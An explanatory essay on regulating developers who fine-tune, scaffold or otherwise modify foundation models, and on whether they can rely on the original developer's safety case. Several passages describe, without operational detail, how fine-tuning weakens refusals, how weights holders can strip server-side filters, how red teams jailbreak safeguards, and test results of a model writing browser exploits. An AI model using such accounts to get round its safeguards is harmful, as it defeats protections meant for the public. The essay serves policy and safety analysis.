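# What Developers Who Modify AI Models Owe When the Original Developer Has a Safety Case

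## Who are upstream and downstream developers, and what are principles and safety cases?

A foundation model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Meta's Llama, is an AI model trained on broad data so that people can adapt it to many tasks. Training one is too expensive for most organisations, but many can afford to modify an existing one. The organisation that trains the original model is the upstream developer, and anyone else who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies it is a downstream developer.

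Lawmakers have concentrated on upstream developers, which usually have the money and staff to test a model and build safeguards for it. But downstream developers may change the model after its release. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) gives the example of an upstream developer that trains its model to refuse requests for advice on acquiring chemical weapons, and a downstream developer that overrides that training. The upstream developer may have met every legal duty and described the model it released accurately to the regulator, but that description is no longer accurate for the model people now use. As one solution, the paper suggests that the downstream developer keep its modified model within the limits of the upstream developer's safety case.

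It is hard to say how much harm modified models have done so far. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable examples, perhaps because it is difficult to prove that a particular modification caused a particular harm, and because journalists who cover AI misuse seldom ask whether somebody had modified the model. In their closest example, developers have modified image generators such as Stable Diffusion in ways that make deepfakes more realistic, but nobody knows whether modified models produced the deepfake pornography reported in the press. The worry is therefore based mainly on what modification can do to a model, and much less on documented harm.

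### From training to use

Upstream developers get computing power from firms such as Nvidia and Amazon Web Services, and data from suppliers such as Common Crawl and Scale AI. They offer their trained models to downstream developers directly or through a model hub or hosting service, such as Hugging Face, Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Azure. Williams and colleagues' examples of downstream developers include Meditron (a medical model), Vicuna (a chatbot) and Agentforce (Salesforce's system for building business agents), as well as individual developers. Users get the finished application through an app store or directly from its developer.

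One company can have several roles in this chain. OpenAI trains GPT models and also runs a store for applications that other people build on them. A company that fine-tunes its own model remains an upstream developer, and rules for upstream developers already cover it. The chain can also include more than one modification. Constellation Research, an analyst firm, quotes an August 2026 report in which Hugging Face names Unsloth as the third-largest source of derivative models on its site. Unsloth is a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-fine-tune builds of other organisations' models, many of them from Alibaba's Qwen family. Somebody who fine-tunes an Unsloth build of Qwen is two steps away from Alibaba, and any assurance that Alibaba gave about the original would have to still hold after both steps.

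Williams and colleagues exclude from their inquiry businesses that use a model unchanged, such as a bank that buys a chatbot for its staff to question. But their list of modifications includes prompting, which means changing the text that goes into a model to steer it, and their example is a prompt that gets the model to work through a problem step by step. Taken literally, this would make anyone who types a careful question a downstream developer. They intend the definition to be broad and accept that a regulator would have to narrow it. A sensible narrowing would cover lasting changes that someone builds into a product and exclude what a single user types into it. A bank that writes standing instructions for its chatbot would still be a borderline case.

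### What downstream developers change

The best-known modification is fine-tuning, which means training a model further, usually on a much smaller dataset than the original, to draw out particular abilities. It alters the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds. Williams and colleagues cite research by Davidson and colleagues in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Developers also change weights by quantizing a model, which means storing its weights at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware, or by merging several models into one.

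Other modifications leave the weights unchanged and alter what surrounds them. A developer can give a model tools, such as a search engine or a web browser. The developer can also write scaffolding, which is software that structures the model's reasoning and passes information between several copies of it. AutoGPT, for example, is scaffolding that lets a language model power an autonomous agent. Another option is to have the model produce many candidate answers and use a second model to pick the best. The resulting systems may do things that the model alone could not.

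An upstream developer typically trains its model to refuse certain requests, and it may add other safeguards, such as filters on inputs and outputs. A downstream developer can remove or replace a filter, or weaken the refusals by fine-tuning, sometimes unintentionally. Modification can also make a model safer or more useful for defence. Williams and colleagues mention a cybersecurity firm that adapts a model to protect networks better, and they point out that upstream developers rarely have the capacity or sector knowledge to do such work themselves.

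How much a downstream developer can change a model depends on its access. A developer that uses an application programming interface (API) sends requests to a model on servers run by the upstream developer or a hosting company, and receives answers. If the service permits fine-tuning, the developer can also send training examples. The company running the servers can inspect those examples, screen the traffic and close the developer's account. A developer that can download the weights can retrain the model as it likes on its own machines, and the upstream developer will probably never know.

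Releases fall at many points between fully closed and fully open, but the contrast matters for deciding who should owe what. Williams and colleagues observe that a developer with the weights may be better equipped to find and reduce the risks of its own changes than one that fine-tuned through an API. So the developers whom the upstream company controls least are also the most able to examine their own work, if they have the skill and money. An API customer depends on the upstream company for much of the information it would need to do this.

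### How many modified models there are

To give a sense of scale, Williams and colleagues cited more than 900,000 models on Hugging Face. That number included original models as well as modified ones, and it is now well out of date. By the end of November 2026, the site held more than 3 million public models, including more than 170,000 derivatives of Qwen, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news article on the company's autumn figures. Constellation Research quotes an August report that counted 82,506 derivatives of Google's models. Together, the two families include at least a quarter of a million modified models, not counting derivatives of Llama and other models.

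The sum depends on what counts as a derivative. Hugging Face (2026) counted some 113,000 Qwen derivatives in March, but over 200,000 when it included every model with the Qwen tag. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in a statement that Fortune (2026) reported in August, about twice what Hugging Face counted that month. Many derivatives are also only slight modifications. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a news summary of Hugging Face's August report, mentions 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into GGUF, a file format people use to run models on their own computers. Many published models are also rarely downloaded. In Hugging Face's March analysis, about half of the models on the site had fewer than 200 downloads, while the 200 most popular accounted for almost half of all downloads.

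The same counts miss much of the modification that takes place, because models that companies fine-tune through an API, or modify and keep on their own servers, do not appear on a public hub. Neither does most scaffolding. Williams and colleagues report that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which permits modification, grew from over 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. These figures hint at how much modification the counts miss, but they are old and include customers who surely modified nothing.

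Developers who modify models include hobbyists, academics, start-ups, multinationals and some malicious actors. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) describes a new layer of intermediaries who compress, fine-tune and repackage the major models before they reach end users. Hugging Face, drawing on data from that research, reports that developers with no company affiliation accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. A duty that suits a company with a safety team may therefore fall on someone working alone.

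### Principles and rules

A legislature can write such a duty as a rule, which prescribes a specific action or limit, or as a principle, which states an outcome and leaves the method to the developer. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with driving. A rule forbids anyone to exceed 70 miles per hour on a motorway, whereas a principle requires drivers to keep to a reasonable speed. For AI, the paper's example of a rule is that a developer must evaluate a frontier model (one at or beyond the current state of the art) for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. Its example of a principle is that frontier AI systems should be "safe and secure".

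Rules and principles differ in who decides what the developer must do, and when. Under a rule, policymakers decide in advance, and an inspector only has to check that the developer complied. Under a principle, the developer decides as it goes along, and the regulator judges afterwards, case by case, whether the decision served the purpose of the law. Rules give more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they become outdated quickly and can encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but create more uncertainty for the developer and more work for the regulator.

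Most actual duties fall between these extremes. A duty to be "safe and secure" leaves nearly everything open. A duty to assess and mitigate unacceptable risk, meaning risk above the maximum set by a regulator or developer, is a little narrower because it requires two activities, but the developer still chooses the tests and safeguards. A duty to evaluate for dangerous capabilities before release specifies one activity and its timing. If the law also specifies the protocol, the developer has almost no judgment left to exercise.

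Schuett and colleagues recommend regulating frontier developers mainly through principles at first, with close oversight, and moving towards rules as knowledge improves. They acknowledge that this advice assumes, among other things, that frontier developers are best placed to innovate on safety and can cope with regulatory uncertainty. These assumptions are plausible for a large laboratory, but not obviously true of a small firm that has fine-tuned somebody else's model, knows only part of how that model was developed and has no lawyer to interpret terms such as "unacceptable". Applying the same principle to both may therefore place a far greater burden on the small firm.

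### Safety cases

A developer bound by a principle needs a way to show that it has complied, such as a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate in a particular setting. The developer usually writes it before a major decision, such as whether to release a model. An independent reviewer then examines it, and it goes to the decision-maker, which may be the company's board or a regulator. The practice came from industries such as energy and transport, where companies had once assured safety by following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not push companies to assess the safety of their systems as a whole. A safety case makes the developer responsible for that assessment, and the reviewer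 presumes the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

A safety case covers one system, while a safety framework is a company-wide policy for managing risk, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A framework typically sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describes the extra protections the company will add if a model crosses them. A developer may build a safety case on its framework, but Buhl and colleagues insist that, besides showing that it followed the framework, the developer must explain why a system below the thresholds is safe enough to release as proposed.

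A system card is a document in which a developer discloses information about a particular system, often including test results. Those results can serve as evidence in a safety case, but a safety case also needs an argument that connects the evidence to a conclusion about risk. For example, a system card might give a model's score on a test of biological knowledge. In a safety case, the developer would have to argue that a model with that score, given its users and safeguards, does not pose unacceptable risk.

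A downstream developer would need that last kind of statement, because it gives conditions to check changes against. A framework governs only the company that adopted it, not whoever downloads the model, and a list of test scores doesn't show which changes would matter. However, Buhl and colleagues wrote for organisations that train complete frontier systems, and they expressly exclude downstream developers who build products on those systems.

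## What does a duty to mitigate unacceptable risk ask of each developer?

Suppose the law requires every developer to assess and mitigate unacceptable risks from its models. An upstream developer might comply by testing its model extensively and writing a safety case, and a downstream developer might comply by keeping its modified model within the bounds of that case. Williams and colleagues state this entire reliance proposal in two sentences, both hedged with "might", and offer it only to illustrate how two developers could satisfy one principle in different ways.

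They come close to it again when they sketch a regime for the few downstream developers that the law might cover. Such a developer would have to show either that its modifications do not increase risk to unacceptable levels or that it has effectively reduced the risk, for instance by adding safeguards or confining the model to a restricted environment. It could do the first by showing that its modifications "do not materially change the original's safety case". This standard is similar to the earlier test but could give a different answer. A safety case might hold as long as the model scores below 40% on a test of dangerous chemistry knowledge. If the original scored 15% and a fine-tuned version scores 38%, the new version is still within the bounds of the case, but a regulator could reasonably call the loss of most of the margin a material change.

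Williams and colleagues also do not settle who decides whether a modified model is still within bounds, or whether a downstream developer has met its duty if the upstream case turns out to be wrong. They recognise that downstream developers need documentation, and that policymakers may have to make upstream developers provide it, but they do not discuss whether it should include the safety case itself. If the upstream developer never wrote a safety case, the downstream developer has none to rely on.

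Reliance deserves more than two sentences because the obvious alternative, requiring downstream developers to write their own safety cases, would take so much work. Williams and colleagues list that duty among the possible obligations, but they worry that if many more organisations had to write safety cases, regulators would have less time to examine each one and there might not be enough qualified people to write them. Reliance would let most downstream developers use an argument that somebody better equipped has already made.

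### What each developer knows and can do

The upstream developer knows how it trained the model, on what data, and what its own tests found. It has the weights, the specialist staff and the computing power to repeat those tests. The downstream developer may know little about any of this, but it knows what it changed, what its product is for and who will use it. If it accidentally weakens a safeguard and has only API access, it may be unable to repair the damage. The upstream developer cannot predict every modification. A thorough test for dangerous capabilities may need experts in biology or cybersecurity, and could easily cost a small firm more than the modification itself.

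*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) proposes four criteria for dividing duties between such parties: control over the model or its use, ability to foresee the harm, benefit from the product, and ability to address the problem. An upstream developer can foresee generic risks, such as a language model's usefulness for writing malware. A company that uses AI to screen job applicants should foresee that the system may discriminate. If it is unclear whether the fine-tuner or the original developer should fix something, Teichmann would ask who controls that aspect of the model and can address it. His answer for a small company that fine-tunes an open model for a niche use is close to the reliance proposal. The company would document the model's limits and test the narrower use, while the original developer would remain responsible for fundamental improvements.

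However, the criteria can conflict. A hobbyist who publishes modified open models has complete control over them, earns nothing from them and may not know how to test for dangerous capabilities. Control suggests a heavy duty, while benefit and capability suggest a light one. Teichmann lets capability temper the other criteria, which is fair to the hobbyist but doesn't reduce the risk, since a model is just as dangerous when its developer lacks resources.

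Every developer can mitigate risk by not releasing the model. Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance under which a developer that suspects it has increased risk should assess the problem, perhaps with the upstream developer, and deploy the model only if it can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Lack of capability may therefore excuse a developer from sophisticated testing, but it is a poor excuse for releasing a model that the developer has reason to think is dangerous.

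### The same duty for four developers

A hypothetical company wants to show that its new model will not help people make chemical weapons. Its safety case has three parts. The company trained the model to refuse such requests. Filters on its servers block harmful answers that the model gives anyway. In the company's tests, even a version of the model without refusals could not plan the hardest laboratory steps.

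The original developer has to run the tests and write the argument, but it also has to consider what others will do with its model. Williams and colleagues suggest that policymakers make this explicit through a duty to work out which modifications are likely to make the risk unacceptable and to put safeguards in place where feasible. If the company sells fine-tuning, it should therefore fine-tune the model itself in the ways its customers are likely to, and check whether the model still refuses the requests it refused before. It cannot try every modification, so it should also leave a buffer between its measured result and its risk threshold.

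Now suppose an agricultural supplier fine-tunes the model through the company's API to answer farmers' questions about pesticides. The supplier chooses the training examples and decides who can use the product, but it cannot inspect the weights or the filters. It can keep weapons-related material out of its examples, check that the fine-tuned model still refuses harmful requests, and ask the company whether the filters also cover fine-tuned models. It should also check whether the pesticide examples have taught the model chemistry that the original lacked. If the refusals have weakened, the supplier can change its examples and try again, report the problem, or withdraw the product. The upstream company remains responsible for most other mitigation. Relying on the safety case is easiest in this situation, because the company that wrote it still operates part of what it depends on.

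A start-up that downloads the weights to build the same product does not have the upstream company's filters running on its machines, so one part of the safety case is missing before the start-up changes anything. If the case covers only the hosted model, the start-up cannot rely on it as it stands. It would have to install comparable filters or show that the other two parts are enough. Nobody upstream will notice if it makes a mistake, but it can train refusals back in if its fine-tuning has damaged them. Williams and colleagues give an example of this kind of duty, in which a developer that has altered the original safeguards would have to add new ones. If the start-up then publishes its own version, it too gives up control, and other developers may want to rely on what it has done.

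The last of the four is a consultancy that builds scaffolding around the model without changing its weights. Its software breaks a research task into steps, searches the scientific literature and passes each step to the model through the API. The filters still run and the model still refuses direct requests, but an agent that can search the literature may get further with laboratory planning than the model did in the upstream tests. A harmful project split into small steps may also consist of requests that each look innocent. The consultancy therefore has to test the agent as a whole. How much testing it needs depends on what the upstream company has already tested. According to Williams and colleagues, some upstream developers, including Anthropic, already test their models with agent scaffolding. A consultancy whose scaffolding closely resembles what the upstream company tested may need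 to do little further testing.

### Which risk has to be acceptable?

A duty to mitigate unacceptable risk requires a threshold for what is unacceptable, and if the regulator hasn't set one, someone else must. A downstream developer that could choose its own threshold would have almost no duty. If it relies on the upstream developer's safety case, it adopts that company's threshold, even if it disagrees with it. Reliance can therefore give a private company's judgment about tolerable risk nearly the force of law, which is a reason for regulators to set the threshold themselves where they can.

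The law also has to specify whether to compare the threshold with the modified model's total risk or only with the risk that the modification added. Williams and colleagues would ideally regulate downstream developers only if their modifications "increase existing risks to an unacceptable level or introduce new, unacceptable risks". The word "level" suggests total risk, although the developer must also have caused an increase. They also suggest that a developer could show that the safety case has not materially changed, which is closer to a test of added risk.

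An invented example shows why the choice matters, though nobody can measure these risks so precisely. The threshold is 10 units of risk, and the original model is at 7. Firm A modifies the original, Firm B modifies Firm A's version, and Firm C modifies Firm B's, each adding 1.4 units. The added-risk test permits each firm to add up to 2 units to the version it started from.

| Version | Added by this firm | Added since the original | Total risk | Passes added-risk test (2 or less)? | Passes total-risk test (10 or less)? |
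|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 7.0 | – | Yes |
| Firm A | 1.4 | 1.4 | 8.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Firm B | 1.4 | 2.8 | 9.8 | Yes | Yes |
| Firm C | 1.4 | 4.2 | 11.2 | Yes | No |

Any one of these changes alone would leave the original model at 8.4, well below the threshold. All three firms therefore pass the added-risk test, and the public ends up with a model above the threshold. Firm C fails the total-risk test, even though its change was no worse than Firm A's. This is hard on Firm C, but a law against unacceptable risk fails if it allows the final version.

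The added-risk test works better if every firm measures from the original model instead of from the version it downloaded. The original leaves 3 units of room, which is the upstream developer's buffer, and the whole chain has to share it. Firm B's version has used 2.8 units, and Firm C's would use 4.2. With a limit of 3 units measured from the original, the added-risk test gives the same results as the total-risk test. Firm C can tell whether it is within the limit only if it knows how large the buffer was and how much of it Firms A and B used.

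Even this assumes that risks add up, which they may not. One firm might remove the refusals from a model too weak to help a poisoner much, and add one unit of risk. Another might give the original model laboratory tools but keep its refusals, and also add one unit. Someone who combines the two changes gets a capable model that refuses nothing, which might add ten units. A developer therefore has to assess the version it releases rather than add up figures for separate changes.

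Small risks can also accumulate across models that share only a common origin. Suppose a regulator will tolerate a 1% chance each year that any modified version of a model contributes to some disaster, and each version carries a 0.1% chance. If the chances are independent, ten versions together stay just under 1%, and the eleventh takes the total to about 1.1%. In practice the chances are probably not independent. A person who wants to misuse a model needs only one, so the hundredth similar version may add very little risk. But every developer could excuse itself by pointing to the others. A duty on individual developers cannot solve this problem, because each sees only its own model. The upstream developer can partly allow for it by leaving a larger buffer, and Williams and colleagues suggest that upstream developers should have to do so if they intend to permit certain types of modification.

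Total risk seems the better legal test because the public is exposed to all of it, but a downstream developer can realistically check only the risk its changes add to the original model. An upstream safety case could connect the two if it states how much risk can be added before the total becomes unacceptable.

### Do the arguments for principles apply downstream?

Schuett and colleagues rest their case for starting with principles on seven assumptions:

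1. People understand the risks of frontier AI poorly, and the risks change quickly.
2. Many safety practices are still at an early stage.
3. Frontier developers are best placed to innovate on safety practices.
4. Frontier developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
5. Regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information.
6. Regulators are better placed to assess what companies do than to write detailed rules.
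7. Frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty.

They accept that a more rule-based approach might be preferable if any of these assumptions is wrong. They also intended the regime for companies that develop frontier systems, and recommended something less onerous for the rest. So if the assumptions fit downstream developers badly, that matters for anyone who wants to extend the principle to them, but it is not an objection to the paper.

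The assumptions that risks are poorly understood and practices are immature also fit developers who modify models well. Williams and colleagues say more research is needed on how likely different modifications are to increase risk. A regulator would struggle to write a reliable list of safe modifications. However, some downstream duties are simple enough for a rule, such as registering with an authority, updating the model's documentation or not fine-tuning on weapons data.

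Innovation is a harder case. Frontier companies employ many of the leading safety researchers, can give them unrestricted access to models and pay them well. They have also invented important methods. Schuett and colleagues mention OpenAI's development of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. A firm that fine-tunes through an API usually has none of these advantages. But a company that adapts a model for hospitals probably knows better than the upstream developer how bad advice could hurt a patient, and Williams and colleagues credit downstream developers with finding safety problems and developing ways to address them. The assumption is plausible for harms specific to the downstream firm's field, but not for something like chemical weapons. This supports letting the firm rely on the upstream developer's work on chemical weapons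 while it remains responsible for working out how its model could harm patients.

Schuett and colleagues expect market pressure to make frontier companies invest too little in safety. They are unsure whether this favours rules or principles, since a company that would interpret a principle in its own favour might also exploit loopholes in a rule. Both points also apply to downstream developers, who have the added temptation to assume that the upstream developer has taken care of safety. Relying on the upstream safety case could encourage this assumption if nobody checks.

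The assumptions about regulators support a different conclusion when applied to downstream developers. Regulators know even less about these developers than about frontier ones, and may not know who they are. Schuett and colleagues put the burden on frontier companies because those companies have the knowledge that regulators lack. Downstream developers often lack it too, so the burden moves from one uninformed party to another unless the upstream developer shares what it knows. It is also unclear whether assessing practices is easier than prescribing them when a regulator would have to assess thousands of developers. Schuett and colleagues suggest that some regulators might work permanently in frontier developers' offices, but regulators could not do this for every company that fine-tunes a model.

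The assumption that developers can handle regulatory uncertainty fits downstream developers worst. Schuett and colleagues defend it on the grounds that frontier developers are few and have millions of customers and market values in the billions. A multinational that fine-tunes another company's model could cope as well, but many start-ups could not. Williams and colleagues expect that some downstream developers would respond to high compliance costs by leaving the market or never entering it. Others might ignore the law because they cannot afford to comply or do not expect anyone to enforce it. A vague duty raises these costs, because a firm has to pay for advice before it knows what it has to do.

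### Can the upstream case supply the missing certainty?

The legal scholar Julia Black argued in 2008 that vague principles can produce over-cautious or formulaic compliance. Schuett and colleagues, who cite her work, similarly argue that principles can lead a firm to do too much or too little, depending on its attitude to risk.

This could happen to the pesticide supplier. Its lawyer might be unable to tell it what "unacceptable" means and advise it to drop the project, so farmers would lose a useful product and nobody would be safer. Or the supplier might buy the same template risk assessment as every other firm in its position, fill in the name of its model and learn nothing about the model. A more reckless firm might conclude that nothing it does could count as unacceptable.

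A defender of the reliance proposal can reply that an upstream safety case with clear limits gives such firms the certainty that the principle lacks. The supplier would check whether it started from the version that the case covers, whether the filters are still on, and whether the fine-tuned model scores below the stated limit on the relevant tests. A small firm has some hope of answering these questions, and it no longer has to judge in the abstract whether its model poses unacceptable risk. The law can stay general while the upstream developer revises its limits as knowledge improves, and a downstream developer with the skill to make its own argument can still do so.

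This is a good reply, but it brings back some of the problems of rules. For the supplier, the limits of the safety case work much like rules, and a firm can comply with each one while overlooking a danger that the upstream developer never considered, such as wrong advice about mixing two pesticides. The duty would still have to cover risks that the firm itself has reason to suspect. The upstream developer also has a stake in where the limits fall. Williams and colleagues warn that making upstream developers responsible for downstream risk could encourage them to prohibit modifications outright and entrench their power. A developer that sets the limits of its own safety case could likewise draw them so tightly that hardly anyone else can build on its model.

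The certainty also depends on how the regulator treats a firm that has stayed within the limits. If the regulator can still declare the risk unacceptable, the supplier is not much better off than before. EU law addresses a similar problem by presuming that a company complies with the law if it follows standards written by an officially appointed body, as Schuett and colleagues explain. A legislature could attach a comparable presumption to staying within an upstream safety case. But a company with a product to sell would have written that case, so the legislature would have good reason to require an independent review first.

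## What does an upstream safety case prove, and for which model?

An upstream safety case always establishes less than proof, and the legal weight it deserves depends on what it does establish. Buhl and colleagues observe that evidence gives reviewers some reason to believe a claim, but that other findings can override this reason. Even a convincing case supports its conclusion only for a particular system under particular conditions. A downstream developer that wants to rely on the case has to find out what those conditions are and whether they still hold after its own changes.

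### The parts of a safety case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives define what counts as safe enough. In their illustrative sketch, risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. They expect early safety cases to use vaguer objectives, or a proxy such as a limit on dangerous capabilities, and perhaps to cover only a few kinds of risk.

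The arguments in a safety case break each objective into smaller claims until each is specific enough for evidence to support it. The evidence might include test results, expert judgments and forecasts of how much people will improve the model after its release. A reviewer has to check that the evidence supports the smaller claims and that together they establish the objective. The case fails if the developer overlooked a way the model could cause harm, even if every test is sound.

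The scope is the part of a safety case that matters most to a downstream developer. Buhl and colleagues want it to describe the system, its safeguards and who has access, and to list which later changes the case covers and which require an updated case. It may also contain an expiry date or exclude uses such as medical diagnosis. Their sketch includes a buffer for a year of improvements in prompting and scaffolding, and for further training with over 10% of the computing power used in pre-training, the long first stage of a model's training. If later changes exceed this buffer, the developer must write a new case.

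Fine-tuning usually takes so little computing power that almost every fine-tuned model seems to fall within a buffer of this size. But a small amount of training can weaken a model's refusals, so computing power is a poor measure of how fine-tuning affects them. This matters only if the safety case relies on the refusals.

### Arguing that the model lacks the capability

An inability argument does not need them. Its claim is that the model could not cause the harm even without any safeguards. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work out such an argument for cyberattacks. They start from the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, which is too vague to test, and replace it with more specific claims in five steps:

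1. They divide cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones.
2. For conventional attacks, they describe risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In their main example, a technical person without security expertise uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
3. They choose proxy tasks that a developer can actually run. For this risk model they use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to break into a system to find a hidden string.
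4. They set a threshold by measuring what people can do on those tasks without the model. The model must not raise the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.
5. They test the model in several set-ups, for example as a person's assistant and as an autonomous agent, and argue that the results reflect the best it can do.

The last step produces a claim that a reviewer can check directly, for example that the model scored no higher than the apprentice on the discovery exercises. Inferring the original claim from that result requires judgment, because the score is informative about power stations only if the exercises resemble attacks on power stations. Goemans and colleagues also propose testing at least the easiest attacks, reasoning that a model that fails at those is unlikely to succeed at harder ones.

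Novel attacks are harder to address because nobody can list them in advance. To address them, the developer has to monitor how people use the model, promise to revise the safety case if a new threat appears, and be able to take the model offline quickly. This works poorly for a model with downloadable weights. Goemans and colleagues note that a developer cannot effectively withdraw such a model, and that monitoring may not catch harm from downstream use in time.

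They call such challenges to the argument "defeaters" and list several others. Evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does badly, and separate scores might not show what the model can do when it combines its skills. The defeaters most relevant to modification concern elicitation, the effort that testers put into bringing out what a model can do. Under the most demanding standard, testers give the model tools, build scaffolding around it and fine-tune it on the task until further work brings little improvement.

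Downstream developers do these same things, so a thorough upstream test in effect tries out many downstream modifications. The inability argument should hold for any modification that adds no more capability than the testers did. It may not hold if a developer has better training material. Goemans and colleagues worry that a state might fine-tune a model on an unpublished database of vulnerabilities that the evaluators never saw. A legitimate security company might have a similar database. Goemans and colleagues recommend setting thresholds conservatively to allow for this, which has the same purpose as the buffer.

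### Arguing that the safeguards are enough

Inability arguments stop working once models become capable enough. In its *System Card* (2026) for a model released in September, for example, Anthropic assumes as a precaution that the model can give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. The company relies on classifiers (programs that detect harmful exchanges), access controls and other protections to keep the risk low. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, similarly proposes arguing from inability while the model lacks the dangerous capability, and from mitigations after that.

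*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the model would help an attacker if it had no safeguards. The paper's hypothetical company trains the model to refuse, verifies customers' identities, runs classifiers on inputs and outputs, and bans suspicious accounts. It also pays people who report jailbreaks (ways around the safeguards) and updates its systems daily to block them. Its safety case rests on three claims: the model can add to the risk only by helping novices along one known route to harm, the safeguards keep that risk below the threshold, and the safeguards stay in place.

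To support the claim about the threshold, the company pays a red team to defeat the safeguards and records how long its members need to get answers to a set of harmful requests. It then estimates yearly harm as

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where *a* is the expected number of attempts, *D* is the expected damage from a successful one, *f(t)* describes how long attackers are willing to spend, and *p(t)* is the chance of success after time *t*. The company calculates this risk with the protected model available and again with no AI model at all, and the difference is the risk that the model adds.

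In the formula, safeguards reduce risk by slowing attackers down. Suppose an attacker needs 80 answers and could get them from the unprotected model in 20 days, at four a day. If getting around the safeguards takes another 40 days, the attacker has the same chance of success on day 60 as they would otherwise have had on day 20. Many attackers will have given up by then. If a downstream developer removes the safeguards, attackers no longer face the 40-day delay, and the risk returns to the level that made the safeguards necessary.

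The company also keeps its red team working after release and gives itself a month to respond to bad results. Clymer and colleagues used example figures to simulate the sudden appearance of a jailbreak that works on every request. The risk took three months to exceed the threshold, so a month was fast enough. They say this is a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and that it suits only harms that take an attacker many requests over days or weeks.

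The claim that the safeguards stay in place gets much less attention. It rests on the company's own commitments and a judgment that nobody outside the company is likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. That judgment is plausible for a model that runs on the company's servers, the only case the paper addresses. But a downstream developer with the weights can remove the safeguards, and may have ordinary reasons to do so, since filters cost money to run, slow the product down and sometimes block harmless questions.

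### What each argument assumes

The following table compares the two worked examples. The last column lists changes that could undermine an assumption. A developer can also make changes that strengthen an assumption, such as offering its product only to vetted staff.

| Assumption about | Inability argument (Goemans and colleagues) | Safeguard argument (Clymer and colleagues) | What a downstream developer can change |
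|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Test results hold for the released model | The model behaves in use as it did in testing | Fine-tune the model or merge it with another |
| Elicitation effort | Testers brought out as much capability as the relevant attackers could | The red team is at least as skilled, equipped and motivated as novice attackers | Use better training data or methods than the testers had |
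| Tools | Tests included tools and scaffolding as good as attackers will have | Estimates of what the unprotected model adds remain correct | Add tools, a search system or stronger scaffolding |
| Safeguards | None needed | Refusals, classifiers, identity checks and bans work at least as well as in testing | Weaken refusals by fine-tuning; with the weights, leave out everything that ran on upstream servers |
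| Users | The tests cover the attackers who matter, and the thresholds match their skills | The attackers are novices with less than $30,000 | Open the product to new groups or skip identity checks |
| Monitoring | The upstream company would notice novel attacks and could withdraw the model | The upstream company keeps testing and corrects problems within a month | Run the model elsewhere, where the upstream company sees nothing |

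A modification can undermine one of these arguments without affecting the other. Removing a filter doesn't affect an inability argument, but it removes part of the basis for a safeguard argument. Adding a literature search tool may invalidate the tests behind an inability argument even if every safeguard keeps running. A downstream developer can't tell which kind of change to worry about if it knows only that the upstream company judged its model safe.

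The assumption about who uses the model is easy to miss because the users can change without any technical work. Clymer and colleagues estimate the time and persistence of lone novices. If a downstream developer sells the same model with the same safeguards to a market that includes trained chemists, those estimates may no longer apply, and the model's test scores will not reveal this.

### One model under two names

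A safety case therefore covers a configuration, meaning the weights together with the safeguards, tools, users and monitoring around them. In September 2026, Anthropic released one model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes them as "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards". Fable is available to everyone, while Mythos has looser safeguards for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access to it.

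The system card shows how much this difference can matter. Anthropic tested Mythos with its safeguards off on known weaknesses in the Firefox browser, in a set-up without some of the browser's usual defences. The model produced a full working exploit in 245 of 250 trials. Anthropic reports no such score for Fable. On most interfaces, Fable's classifiers send flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers flagged requests consistently in every cyber test Anthropic ran. Anthropic concludes that Fable gives an attacker nothing that Opus 4.8 doesn't already offer.

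That conclusion is about the classifiers. The weights are identical, and Anthropic describes its cyber safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible to defeat. Anthropic had released the previous generation in the same way, and its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that people could use Fable 5 to cause serious damage if the safeguards were absent.

Suppose a security company with access to Mythos builds a code-checking product on it and sells the product to anyone who will pay. The company has not changed the weights, but the argument for Fable doesn't apply because the product lacks Fable's classifiers, and the argument for Mythos doesn't apply because it depended on vetted users. Anthropic sells a comparable product, Claude Security, which uses Mythos to find vulnerabilities and suggest patches for a human to review. Its enterprise customers can use Mythos only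 through Claude Security. If the security company's product instead let customers ask Mythos anything, that product would need its own argument.

Smaller differences count too. When Anthropic tested the model on its own chat website, the site's standing safety instructions improved how the model handled harmful requests. A customer that reaches the model through the API and writes its own instructions cannot assume the same improvement. Some of the biological results come from an earlier version that Anthropic trained without the usual refusals, because refusals can hide what a model is able to do. Anthropic considers that version representative. Such results indicate to a downstream developer what the model could do if its safeguards failed, but they are useful only if the developer knows which version produced them.

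### Objections from safety engineering

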